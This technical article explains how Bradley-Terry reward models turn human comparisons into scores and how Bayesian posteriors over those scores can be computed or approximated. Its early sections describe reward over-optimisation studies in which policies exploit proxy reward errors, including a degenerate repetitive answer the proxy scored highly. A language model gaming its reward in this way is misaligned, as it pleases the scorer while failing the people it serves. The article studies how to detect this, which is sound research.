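# Posterior uncertainty in Bradley-Terry reward models as a signal of reward over-optimisation

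## Reward models, Bradley-Terry scores and over-optimisation

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, intended to reflect how much people would like the response. Developers of language models use reward models because human judgement is slow and expensive. Tens of thousands of human comparisons can train a reward model, which can then score any number of responses. The policy is the language model that writes the responses, and further training or sampling steers it towards higher scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

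A reward model learns from a limited sample of human judgements, so some of its scores are wrong. A policy trained hard enough to maximise those scores will increasingly produce responses whose scores are too high. The score then keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is known as over-optimisation or, in many papers, reward hacking. One proposed safeguard is to measure how firmly the data support each score. Bayesian statistics does this with the posterior, a probability distribution over the possible scores given the human comparisons. A wide posterior is meant to warn of over-optimisation without the cost of new human judgements.

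### From comparisons to scores

People often find it easier to pick the better of two things than to grade either one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) relied on this to train simulated robots and game-playing agents from human choices between video clips a second or two long. The same method works for text, where an annotator sees a prompt with two responses and chooses one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real example in which two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma"; the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second, and that choice is the only label the reward model gets from the pair.

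Turning choices into scores takes a rule that connects the two. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a latent number, its skill, and makes the chance that A beats B depend only on the difference in skill:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, and a response's skill r is its reward. Elo chess ratings work in much the same way. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance, rising to 88% for a difference of 2 and more than 99% for a difference of 5.

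Training adjusts the network's weights until the choices that annotators made become probable under this formula. For a pair in which the annotator preferred A, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

Suppose the network currently scores A at 2 and B at 1. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.31; if the annotator chose B, it is 1.31. The slope of the loss, which drives the change in the weights, is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so a surprising label moves the scores almost three times as much as an expected one. A pair that the network already ranks correctly by a wide margin barely changes the weights. The network is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by a head that produces one number.

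The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as scores of 2 and 1, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies, as Liu and colleagues stress. Because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, the zero point can also differ between prompts. A reward of 7 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing what other responses to that prompt would get.

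### Two ways of raising the score

The simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the policy's weights. The other way is reinforcement learning, which changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Both move the output away from that of the starting model, the reference policy, and researchers measure the move by the KL divergence. This is the average, over responses from the new policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable the new policy makes them than the reference policy did. It is zero when the two policies agree, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For best-of-n sampling the usual figure is

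KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

which comes to 0.19 nats for n = 2, about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 8.4 for n = 12,500. Once n is large, each doubling adds only about 0.7 nats, so strong optimisation by this route quickly gets expensive. Papers long treated the formula as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound, with a counterexample that fits in a sentence. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, the most that selection can do is return the better one every time, which costs log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n grows, while the formula increases without limit. The bound is nearly tight when every single response is so improbable that n draws hardly ever repeat one, a condition that long free-form answers usually meet.

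In reinforcement learning the KL divergence enters as a penalty. Training seeks the policy π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, reference policy)

where β sets the price of moving away. Algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) do this by subtracting β times the log probability ratio from each response's reward. The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form: it multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. The exponential shows what a scoring error can do. With β at 0.1, a response whose reward is one point too high ends up about 22,000 times likelier, relative to its rivals, than it ought to be. The penalty restrains all movement alike, whether or not the reward that prompted it was deserved.

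### Measuring over-optimisation

Measuring over-optimisation as it develops requires knowing the true quality of the policy's responses at many stages, and human ratings at that scale are too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the "gold" reward in place of human raters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model, which was not used in the optimisation.

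As optimisation went on, the proxy reward kept climbing, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted separately to each method, the gold reward followed

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a describes the early gain and b the rate at which over-optimisation reduces it, so the best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose this curve from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. At any given KL divergence, training with a KL penalty gave no higher gold reward than training without one, so the penalty's effect resembled early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that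 this result may depend on the training settings.

The paper acknowledges that its design captures only a proxy's failure to reproduce the labels. The design treats the gold model as correct by definition, so it cannot capture any failure of the labels to reflect what people want.

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of severe over-optimisation. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and the proxy about a hundredth of that. After long reinforcement learning, the policy was asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community. It replied with a string of phrases about compliance and integrity that broke down into "ensure quality and quality and quality". The proxy scored this at 7.1 and the gold model at −0.9. The two scales have different zeros, so the difference between these scores is not meaningful, but the proxy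 reward had risen throughout training while the gold reward had collapsed after a few thousand steps. The pairs used to train the proxy came from the policy before this training, so they probably contained nothing like this text that would have taught the proxy to score it low. In its simplest form, the argument for a Bayesian reward model is that inflated scores should be most common where training data are sparse, which is also where the posterior should be wide.

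### What newer models have changed

These experiments used models that are small or old by 2026 standards, but the same pattern appears in newer work, including work that trains no separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar degradation at high KL divergence under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found it with rewards from a language model that grades answers against a written checklist. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions and had a stronger model regrade its answers on a separate benchmark. The score from the stronger model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the stronger model's score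 fell by about 22 points from its peak.

More comparison data raises the achievable gold reward, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward that selection could reach grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The paper's theoretical argument is that M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, a policy can do no better than pick the best response it has information about, and the largest of N draws from a normal distribution grows only as the square root of 2 log N. The KL divergence up to which optimisation is useful therefore rises with log M, by about 0.7 nats for each doubling of the data. For the smallest proxies, a plain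 logarithm fits the measurements almost exactly as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for its exact form.

Fresh data from the policy's current output, by contrast, covers the regions the policy has moved into. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) retrained their proxy on such data over four rounds, using small models. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, and most of the gains had flattened out after the third, but a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every variant they tried.

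*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) gives reason to doubt that accuracy on held-out comparisons can identify a risky reward model. Its reward models were language models that read two stories and wrote a verdict. Training one of them to reason before its verdict raised its agreement with the gold model on fixed test pairs from 60% to about 83%. The policy that learned from the trained judge reached a gold Elo rating of 803, then fell to 501 by the last step compared, where the policy that learned from the untrained judge was at 542. The trained judge did produce the higher peak, the gold model is itself a learned judge from the same model family, and these were single runs. Even so, accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is a poor guide to accuracy on the pairs a policy will produce later.

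None of this makes decline inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so best-of-n sampling against it does no harm. Errors matter when they favour the responses that optimisation will select. A useful warning therefore has to apply to individual responses rather than to the reward model as a whole.

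### Two kinds of uncertainty

The obvious candidate for such a warning is the preference probability that the Bradley-Terry formula already provides. However, a prediction near 50% can arise in two different ways, so it does not necessarily indicate doubt.

Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the labels themselves. If a thousand people compare two competent poems and split evenly, a prediction of 50% is correct, and asking another thousand would not change it. Such disagreement is common. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75%, and flipped a quarter of their synthetic labels to imitate this disagreement. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data, and more comparisons would reduce it. A reward model trained only on cooking questions may also give 50% to a pair of answers about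 tax law, because nothing in its training separates them. A few hundred comparisons on tax law could change that prediction substantially.

The same ambiguity affects every other value. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, puts an upper and a lower bound around each score and calculates the highest and lowest preference probabilities those bounds allow. Two responses with scores of 1 and 0 give a prediction of 73%, however uncertain the scores are. If each score is accurate to within 0.2, the probability lies between 65% and 80%, but if each is accurate only to within 2, it could be anywhere between 5% and 99%.

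The predicted probability is misleading for over-optimised responses. A response that scores seven points above its rival gets a predicted preference of 99.9%, and optimisation searches for such responses. If some of them score highly because of errors in the reward model, the predicted preference will still be nearly certain. Detecting these errors requires a separate measure of epistemic uncertainty, meaning how far a score, or the difference between two scores, could move and still fit the annotators' comparisons. The standard deviation of the posterior, or posterior spread, is meant to measure this. It can reliably flag wrongly scored responses only if the reward model's errors come mainly from missing data and the posterior widens where data are missing.

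## The exact posterior over Bradley-Terry skills

The Bradley-Terry model originally applied to a fixed set of items that are compared repeatedly, such as the teams in a league. Each item has its own skill and there is no neural network, so we can compute the posterior to any desired accuracy. This makes it a good setting for studying how missing comparisons widen the posterior and how much of the width comes from the prior.

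### Prior times likelihood

Bayes' theorem makes the posterior proportional to the prior times the likelihood. The prior describes the skills before any comparisons, and the usual choice gives each skill an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The likelihood is the product of the Bradley-Terry probabilities of all the results. For skills r this gives

posterior(r) ∝ ∏ exp(−r(i)² / 2s²) × ∏ σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

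where the first product runs over items and the second over comparisons.

The right-hand side is easy to evaluate for any set of skills. Turning it into a probability distribution requires dividing by its integral over all the skills, and every mean or standard deviation requires another such integral. These integrals have no closed form because each comparison multiplies the normal prior by a logistic factor, and the product is no longer normal. In 1973, Davidson and Solomon used a different prior, which gives a posterior of the same mathematical form. Leonard recommended normal priors instead in 1977, and *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package* (Issa Mattos and Martins Silva Ramos, 2021) adopts them because they are easier to interpret and extend. With normal priors, we have to approximate the posterior or sample from it.

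The log posterior is strictly concave, so it has exactly one peak, which ordinary optimisation can find. Each comparison contributes a concave term, because the second derivative of log σ(z) is −σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is always negative. The normal prior adds a further −1/s² to the second derivative in every direction, which makes the concavity strict. Finding the peak amounts to logistic regression with a penalty on the squares of the skills, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*.

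### Three wins out of three

Suppose A has beaten B in all three of their comparisons, and the skills have independent standard normal priors. The difference d = r(A) − r(B) then has prior mean 0 and variance 2, and the likelihood is σ(d)³. The likelihood keeps rising with d, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of d, the value that makes the results most probable, is infinite. This implies that B has no chance of ever beating A.

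Larger datasets can fail in the same way if even one item is unbeaten. Fang and colleagues cite Ford's 1957 theorem that the maximum likelihood estimate is finite only if, however the items are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

The posterior density of d is proportional to exp(−d²/4) × σ(d)³, and numerical integration gives a mean of 1.42 and a standard deviation of 1.03. The probability that A is the better item is 92%. The peak is at 1.29, slightly below the mean, because three wins for A are strong evidence against a large advantage for B but almost no evidence against a large advantage for A. Averaged over the posterior, A's chance of winning the next comparison is 76%, whereas using only the mean difference would give about 80%.

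The posterior depends heavily on the prior here. The table gives the posterior mean of the difference, followed by its standard deviation, for two prior widths.

| A's record against B | Prior s = 1 | Prior s = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No comparisons | 0, 1.41 | 0, 4.24 |
| One win | 0.73, 1.21 | 3.12, 2.87 |
| Three wins | 1.42, 1.03 | 4.12, 2.54 |

Three wins and no losses suggest a lower limit for the skill difference but no upper limit, so the upper limit has to come from the prior. The prior matters less when there are both wins and losses. After 20 wins and 10 losses, the posterior standard deviation would be about 0.4 under either prior.

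### The overall level

Predictions depend only on differences in skill, so the three results carry no information about r(A) + r(B), which has variance 2 under the posterior, as it did under the prior. In *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models*, Caron and Doucet (2010) derive the same separation for any number of items under their prior, with the data determining the relative skills and leaving the overall scale to the prior alone.

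In the example, A's skill has a posterior standard deviation of 0.87. Unlimited comparisons with B would reduce the uncertainty in the difference between their skills to almost nothing, but could not bring A's standard deviation below 0.71. The standard deviation of a single skill therefore includes uncertainty about where zero lies as well as uncertainty about the item, while a difference between skills is unaffected by where zero lies. The same distinction applies to neural reward models.

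Some methods, such as the sampler in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), remove the ambiguity by forcing the skills to sum to zero. A normal prior centred on zero is a softer constraint with much the same effect.

### Choosing a prior

Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, sets four conditions for a prior that is to rate sports teams fairly:

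- Swapping two items should leave it unchanged.
- Swapping winning and losing should leave it unchanged.
- It should be a proper distribution, with total probability 1.
- Dropping an item from the list should not alter the prior for the rest.

The last condition also matters for rewards, because one can always add more responses to a list. Several standard priors fail it, including the Jeffreys prior, which statisticians derive from the likelihood.

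Independent normal priors with a common variance meet all four conditions. So does the type III generalised logistic distribution, whose density is proportional to [σ(r)σ(−r)]^η. This prior has the same effect as adding η wins and η losses for every item against an imaginary opponent of skill zero. With η = 1 its variance is about 3.3. It looks much like a normal distribution but has heavier tails, so it pulls extreme skills toward zero less strongly.

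The gamma prior is convenient for computation but fails the second condition. It applies to exp(r), which must be positive, rather than to r. Caron and Doucet show that independent gamma priors with the same parameters give the normalised strengths a Dirichlet distribution, and Whelan shows that this distribution treats winning and losing differently when there are three or more items. With a gamma shape parameter of 1, Whelan's formula makes one item lying three points below two equal ones about 3.1 times as plausible as one lying three points above them. The prior therefore makes very weak items more likely than very strong ones. That might be a reasonable belief about responses, but it should be a deliberate choice.

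None of the four conditions determines the width of the prior. Phelan and Whelan (2017), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Bradley-Terry for Applications in Major League Baseball*, estimate it from the previous season and then update it with data from the current one. Their estimate for 2016 is s = 0.26, which gives a team one standard deviation above average about a 57% chance of beating an average team. With a prior that narrow, three straight wins would raise the expected skill difference only to about 0.19.

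### The comparison graph

With more items, the uncertainty depends on who has met whom. One can draw this as a graph, with a point for each item and a line between any two that have met. If i and j have met n(i,j) times and i wins with probability p, the line has weight

w(i,j) = n(i,j) × p(1 − p)

The information matrix is the negative Hessian of the log posterior. Its diagonal entry for item i is 1/s² plus the sum of the weights of all lines at i, and its off-diagonal entry for items i and j is −w(i,j). When data are plentiful, the inverse of this matrix approximates the posterior covariance. Without the prior term 1/s², every row would sum to zero and the matrix would have no inverse, because comparisons alone don't determine the overall level of the skills.

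An electrical analogy makes the inverse easier to picture. Treat each line as a wire whose conductance is its weight. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove that in large, sufficiently well-connected graphs the maximum likelihood estimate of a skill difference is approximately normal, with variance equal to the effective resistance between the two items. The rules for combining resistors then apply:

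- If A and B are evenly matched and have met 100 times, the weight is 25, the variance 1/25 = 0.04 and the standard deviation 0.2.
- If A and C have never met but each has met an equally good B 100 times, the resistances add. The variance is 0.08 and the standard deviation 0.28.
- If A and C are also connected through D in the same way, the second route halves the resistance and the variance returns to 0.04.

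With the weights held fixed, adding a comparison anywhere in the graph can lower a resistance but never raise it. Han and colleagues show that in a well-connected graph where each pair meets at most once, the resistance between two items depends mainly on how many comparisons each has had. For evenly matched items with n₁ and n₂ comparisons, the variance is roughly 4 × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂). If the first item has 500 comparisons and the second has 20, the variance is about 0.21, and the second item contributes 0.20 of it.

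Resistance captures only part of the error, however. The bound that Han and colleagues prove has a second term, which depends on how well connected the entire graph is. They give the example of two items that are each compared L times with each of the remaining items but never with each other. As the number of remaining items grows, the resistance between the two falls towards zero, but the second term does not fall. In an unevenly connected graph, a small estimated variance may therefore understate the error.

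The factor p(1 − p) also matters, because a comparison with a predictable result adds little information. The factor is 0.25 for an even match and 0.018 when the skills differ by 4, so about 14 comparisons of the second kind give as much information as one of the first. Items far above the rest stay uncertain unless they are compared with near-equals, which is a problem when the aim is to pick the best. Seymour, Nyarko-Agyei and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in *Comparative Judgement Modeling to Map Forced Marriage at Local Levels*, where 12 people with relevant expertise made 1,848 comparisons between 76 districts of an English county. The districts with the highest and lowest estimated rates had the widest posteriors. Seymour and colleagues suggest that the judges disagreed about the extremes, but the model would produce the same pattern even if the judges agreed.

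Caron and Doucet analysed the 2002 NASCAR season with an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that handles whole finishing orders. Their analysis shows how sparse data affect a ranking. P. Jones entered one race and finished fourth, while M. Martin entered 36 and finished about 12th on average.

| Driver | Races | Maximum likelihood skill | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
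| P. Jones | 1 | 2.74 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| M. Martin | 36 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.17 |

Maximum likelihood puts Jones far ahead on the basis of one race. The posterior mean reverses the order, and the large posterior standard deviation reflects how little data there is on Jones. An earlier maximum likelihood analysis had to leave out four other drivers because they had finished last in every race they entered, but the Bayesian analysis could include them.

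Preference data for language models are even sparser. Fang and colleagues list HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences between responses, as having 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 responses, with each response compared once. If every response had its own independent skill, the graph would consist of isolated pairs. Each pair would match the "one win" row above, where a comparison narrows the standard deviation only from 1.41 to 1.21. A posterior over reward differences can become much narrower than this only if each comparison also gives information about other responses, as it does when one network computes all the scores.

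### Sampling the posterior

Numerical integration works well for one skill difference but is infeasible for hundreds of skills. The standard alternative is to draw many samples from the posterior and compute their means and standard deviations. Gibbs sampling does this by drawing each group of unknowns in turn from its distribution given the current values of the others.

Caron and Doucet made this easy for the Bradley-Terry model by adding latent variables, extra unknowns that simplify the calculation. Imagine each comparison as a race in which item i arrives after a random, exponentially distributed time with rate λ(i) = exp(r(i)). The chance that i arrives before j is λ(i) / (λ(i) + λ(j)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. For each pair that has met, let Z be the sum of the winning times over all its races. With gamma priors of shape a and rate b, the sampler repeats two steps:

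1. For each pair, draw Z from a gamma distribution with shape n(i,j) and rate λ(i) + λ(j).
2. For each item, draw λ(i) from a gamma distribution with shape a plus its number of wins, and rate b plus the sum of the Z values for its pairs.

The three-wins example can be used to check a sampler. In the second step, A's shape is a + 3 and B's is a, with the same rate, so A's chance of winning has a beta distribution with parameters a + 3 and a, whatever the value of Z. With a = 1, the difference in skill has mean 1.83 and standard deviation 1.39, which a correct sampler should reproduce. These figures differ from the earlier ones only because the prior is different.

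This method needs independent gamma priors. For normal priors, Seymour and colleagues use a different latent variable, the Pólya-Gamma variable, which gives each pair a random positive weight. Given these weights, the skills have a multivariate normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse of a matrix like the information matrix above, with the random weights in place of n × p(1 − p). The skills can also be correlated in the prior. Seymour and colleagues used a prior in which neighbouring districts tend to have similar rates, so a comparison involving one district also informed the estimates for its neighbours. Their 5,000 rounds of sampling took 54 seconds on a desktop computer.

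The overall level causes trouble here too, because a sampler can drift slowly along the direction that the data do not constrain. Caron and Doucet redraw the overall scale from its prior after each round, which they report can greatly speed up exploration of the posterior.

Gibbs sampling is exact in the sense that its averages converge on the true posterior values as the number of rounds grows. With 10,000 independent draws, the mean in the three-wins example would have a standard error of about 0.01. Successive Gibbs draws are correlated, so reaching that accuracy takes more than 10,000 rounds. A long enough run is a suitable reference for judging faster approximations, such as expectation propagation and the Laplace approximation. Caron and Doucet ran 10,000 rounds on 65,053 chess games between 8,631 players, and averaging over the posterior predicted later games better than using its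 peak alone. A similar run after every new batch of comparisons would be slow, which is the main reason to use the faster methods.

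## Expectation propagation and other approximations to the skill posterior

The faster methods replace the posterior with a simpler distribution, usually a normal one, which needs only a mean for each skill and a covariance matrix. The Laplace approximation takes these numbers from the posterior's peak. Expectation propagation (EP) takes them from averages over the whole distribution, which usually gives a better estimate of the spread. Many practical systems also treat the skills as independent, which can distort the spread of the difference between two skills far more than the choice between Laplace and EP.

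### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with the normal distribution whose log density peaks at the same point with the same curvature. For Bradley-Terry skills, its covariance is the inverse of the information matrix from the previous section, evaluated at the peak.

*Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) applies this method to a language model judge that returns the probability p that one text beats another, instead of picking a winner. If d is the difference in skill, each comparison contributes the factor σ(d)^p × (1 − σ(d))^(1−p). The second derivative of its logarithm is −σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), which does not depend on p. The value of p therefore affects the spread of the Laplace approximation only by moving the peak, and the same is true of the outcome when comparisons are recorded as ordinary wins and losses.

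In the three-wins example, d has prior mean 0 and variance 2. The peak is where the pull of the prior balances that of the wins:

d/2 = 3 × (1 − σ(d)), which gives d = 1.29

The curvature at the posterior's peak is 0.5 + 3σ(d)(1 − σ(d)) = 1.007, so the Laplace approximation has a standard deviation of 1.00. Its mean and standard deviation are both below the exact values of 1.42 and 1.03, because the posterior is skewed and a normal distribution centred on the peak misses much of the long right-hand tail. Laplace gives a 4.3% chance that A leads by more than 3, compared with 6.8% under the exact posterior.

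A wider prior makes the skew worse. If each skill has a prior standard deviation of 3, the Laplace approximation gives a mean of 2.88 and a standard deviation of 2.20, while the exact values are 4.12 and 2.54. The error shrinks as both sides accumulate wins and losses, because the posterior then approaches a normal shape. This doesn't happen in preference data where each response appears in a single comparison, because each response then has only a win or only a loss.

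### Expectation propagation, one comparison at a time

Minka (2001), in *Expectation Propagation for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, introduced EP as a refinement of an older single-pass method. The posterior is a product of the prior and one factor for each comparison. EP pairs each of these true factors with an approximate factor that has the shape of a normal curve, so the product of the prior and all the approximate factors is itself normal. It then improves the approximate factors in turn. For a comparison between A and B the steps are:

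1. Divide the current approximation by this comparison's approximate factor. The result is the cavity distribution, which contains the prior and every other comparison.
2. Multiply the cavity by the true factor, σ(d) if A won.
3. Compute the mean and variance of that product, and take the normal distribution that has the same two values.
4. Divide this normal distribution by the cavity. The quotient is the new approximate factor.

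EP repeats these steps over all comparisons until the factors stop changing. Step 3 matches the mean and variance because the resulting normal distribution has a smaller KL divergence from the product in step 2 than any other normal distribution. Using the cavity ensures that no comparison counts twice, and that each approximate factor is most accurate for skill values that are likely given the rest of the data.

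Dividing one normal distribution by another is a subtraction. With m for a mean and V for a variance, step 4 is

1/V(factor) = 1/V(new) − 1/V(cavity)

m(factor)/V(factor) = m(new)/V(new) − m(cavity)/V(cavity)

All approximate factors start out flat, so for the first of A's three wins the cavity is just the prior. Multiplying it by σ(d) and integrating gives a mean of 0.73 and a variance of 1.47. The precision (one over the variance) rises from 0.50 to 0.68, so the new factor has precision 0.18, or a standard deviation of 2.36, and its mean is 2.75. A single win has the same effect as a very noisy measurement of 2.75 for the skill difference. The table shows the calculation for all three wins, with each mean followed by its standard deviation.

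| Stage | Approximation to d | Latest approximate factor |
|---|---|---|
| After the first win | 0.73, 1.21 | 2.75, 2.36 |
| After the second win | 1.14, 1.09 | 2.85, 2.46 |
| After the third win | 1.42, 1.00 | 2.96, 2.57 |
| After further passes, at convergence | 1.42, 1.02 | 2.97, 2.57 |

The first pass gives the three wins different factors, even though they are identical evidence. The first win looked informative because A and B were level at that point, but A was already the favourite by the third win. Later passes recompute the first win's factor with the other two in the cavity, which widens it, until all three factors agree. Minka reports that four or five passes are typically enough.

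| Method | Prior s = 1 | Prior s = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.42, 1.03 | 4.12, 2.54 |
| EP | 1.42, 1.02 | 4.11, 2.33 |
| Laplace | 1.29, 1.00 | 2.88, 2.20 |

EP's mean is almost exact under both priors. Its standard deviation is less than 1% too small under the narrow prior and 8% too small under the wide one, because each moment match approximates the other two wins' non-normal factors as normal. With a single comparison there are no other factors to approximate, so EP's mean and variance are exact, but its symmetric approximation still misses the posterior's skew. After three wins under the narrow prior, EP's estimate of the chance of a lead above 3 is 6.1%, which is closer to the true 6.8% than Laplace's estimate but still low.

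EP also estimates the evidence, which is the probability of the data under the model before any of the data are seen. In the first pass under the narrow prior, the integrals in step 2 give A chances of 0.50, 0.64 and 0.72 of winning each successive comparison. Their product is 0.228, which matches the exact probability of three straight wins to three decimal places. Under the wide prior, the exact probability is 0.37. Three comparisons are not much to judge the priors by, but comparing the evidence over a whole dataset is a reasonable way to choose the prior's width.

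### The probit shortcut and TrueSkill

Step 3 requires the area, mean and variance of a normal curve multiplied by a logistic curve, and none of these has a closed form. Since the true factor depends only on d, the integrals are one-dimensional, and quadrature, a weighted sum over about twenty values of d, is accurate enough. The alternative is to replace the logistic function σ with Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function, for which the integrals have simple formulas. Φ(d/1.7) differs from σ(d) by less than 0.01 everywhere. With Φ(d/1.7), the first win gives a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 1.22, almost the same as before.

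The substitution does less well with upsets. At d = −6, the logistic function gives A a 0.25% chance of winning, while the probit gives about 0.02%. If A is 6 points ahead of B, give or take 1, and then loses, the logistic update lowers the expected lead by about 1.0 and the probit update by about 1.7. Annotators sometimes click the wrong response, and one such mistake moves the scores further in a probit model.

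The best-known use of the probit formulas is TrueSkill, which Microsoft built to match players on Xbox Live. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel assume in *TrueSkill* that a player's performance in a game varies around their skill with variance β², and that the better performance wins. This is Thurstone's model of paired comparison. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) contrasts TrueSkill with Glicko, a chess rating system that also tracks uncertainty but uses the Bradley-Terry model.

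Write m(A) and V(A) for the mean and variance of A's skill. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which recommends TrueSkill's variance for finding language models that need more evaluation, sets out the update after A beats B in a form equivalent to this:

c² = 2β² + V(A) + V(B), t = (m(A) − m(B)) / c

v(t) = φ(t)/Φ(t), w(t) = v(t) × (v(t) + t)

m(A) increases by v(t) × V(A)/c

m(B) decreases by v(t) × V(B)/c

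V(A) is multiplied by 1 − w(t) × V(A)/c², and V(B) by 1 − w(t) × V(B)/c²

Here φ is the standard normal density. The function v is large when the underdog wins and close to zero when the favourite wins, so an expected result barely changes the ratings. The change is also proportional to the player's variance, so a newcomer's rating moves faster than a veteran's.

Xbox Live started every player at a mean of 25 with a standard deviation of 8.33, and set β to half that standard deviation. If two new players play each other and draws are impossible, the winner's mean rises to 29.2, the loser's falls to 20.8, and both standard deviations fall to 7.19. Leaderboards displayed the mean minus three standard deviations, which is 0 for a new player and, after this game, 7.6 for the winner and −0.8 for the loser. Players could reach the top only if they had a high mean and had played many games to reduce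 their standard deviation.

Herbrich and colleagues tested TrueSkill on thousands of games from the trial version of Halo 2. In one-on-one games, it predicted the wrong winner 32.4% of the time, compared with 33.2% for Elo, which does not track uncertainty. The gap was wider in a second test, where each system predicted the fifth of the games that the other considered most evenly matched. TrueSkill was wrong on 31% of the games Elo chose, while Elo was wrong on 41% of the games TrueSkill chose. Over the full set of games between small teams, however, Elo was slightly more accurate. These tests measure how well each system predicts winners and do not directly test whether TrueSkill's standard deviations are the right size.

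### Gamma factors for the logistic model

Another way to avoid the difficult integrals is to keep the logistic model and change the approximation to the posterior. Minka observes in *Power EP* that EP is hard to apply when a factor is difficult to integrate, but that some power of the factor may be easy to integrate. Power EP fits an approximation to that power and then converts it into an approximation to the original factor.

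Guiver and Snelson (2009), in *Bayesian inference for Plackett-Luce ranking models*, apply this to rankings. The Plackett-Luce model builds a ranking from the top down, choosing each next item from those left with probability proportional to its strength λ = exp(r). With two items there is one choice to make, and its probability is the Bradley-Terry formula λ(A)/(λ(A) + λ(B)). The sum in the denominator is what makes the integral hard. Raising the factor to the power −1 turns it upside down:

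(λ(A) + λ(B)) / λ(A) = 1 + λ(B)/λ(A)

Each term is now a product of functions that each depend on only one strength. If each λ has a gamma distribution, the average of λ(B) is its shape divided by its rate, and the average of 1/λ(A) is its rate divided by (its shape − 1). Multiplying the gamma distribution for A by the inverted factor gives a mixture of two gamma distributions whose shapes differ by 1, and the same is true for B.

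Each update starts by removing the old approximation to the factor. Because the algorithm fits the inverse of the factor, it does this by multiplying the current gamma distributions by the approximate factor once more. It then multiplies by the inverse of the true factor and, for each item, finds the gamma distribution with the same mean and variance as the resulting mixture. To reverse the effect of the inversion, it squares each item's old distribution and divides by the fitted one. Guiver and Snelson warn that the algorithm fails if an intermediate gamma distribution becomes improper, though they had not seen this happen in practice.

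In tests on simulated rankings of ten items with known strengths, the method's estimated distributions narrowed around the true values as the number of rankings rose from 5 to 5,000. With film ratings from 943 people, war films ranked highest of 18 genres, with a standard deviation of about 4% of their estimated strength. Among the 32 people aged 55 to 59, the figure was 19%. That is about 5 times as large, close to the factor of 5.4 expected from the square root of the ratio of the sample sizes.

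Guiver and Snelson also analysed the 2002 NASCAR season, so their results can be compared with Caron and Doucet's Gibbs sampling results. Converted from strengths to skills, the gamma distributions from power EP give a standard deviation of 0.53 for Jones, who had a single race, and 0.17 for Martin. The sampler gives 0.48 and 0.17. The gap between the two drivers' mean skills is 0.67 by power EP and 0.68 by sampling. The two analyses may have used different priors, so the small discrepancy for Jones may not be an approximation error. Power EP ranked Morgan Shepherd last, after poor results in five races, whereas maximum likelihood ranked Hideo Fukuyama last based on two races.

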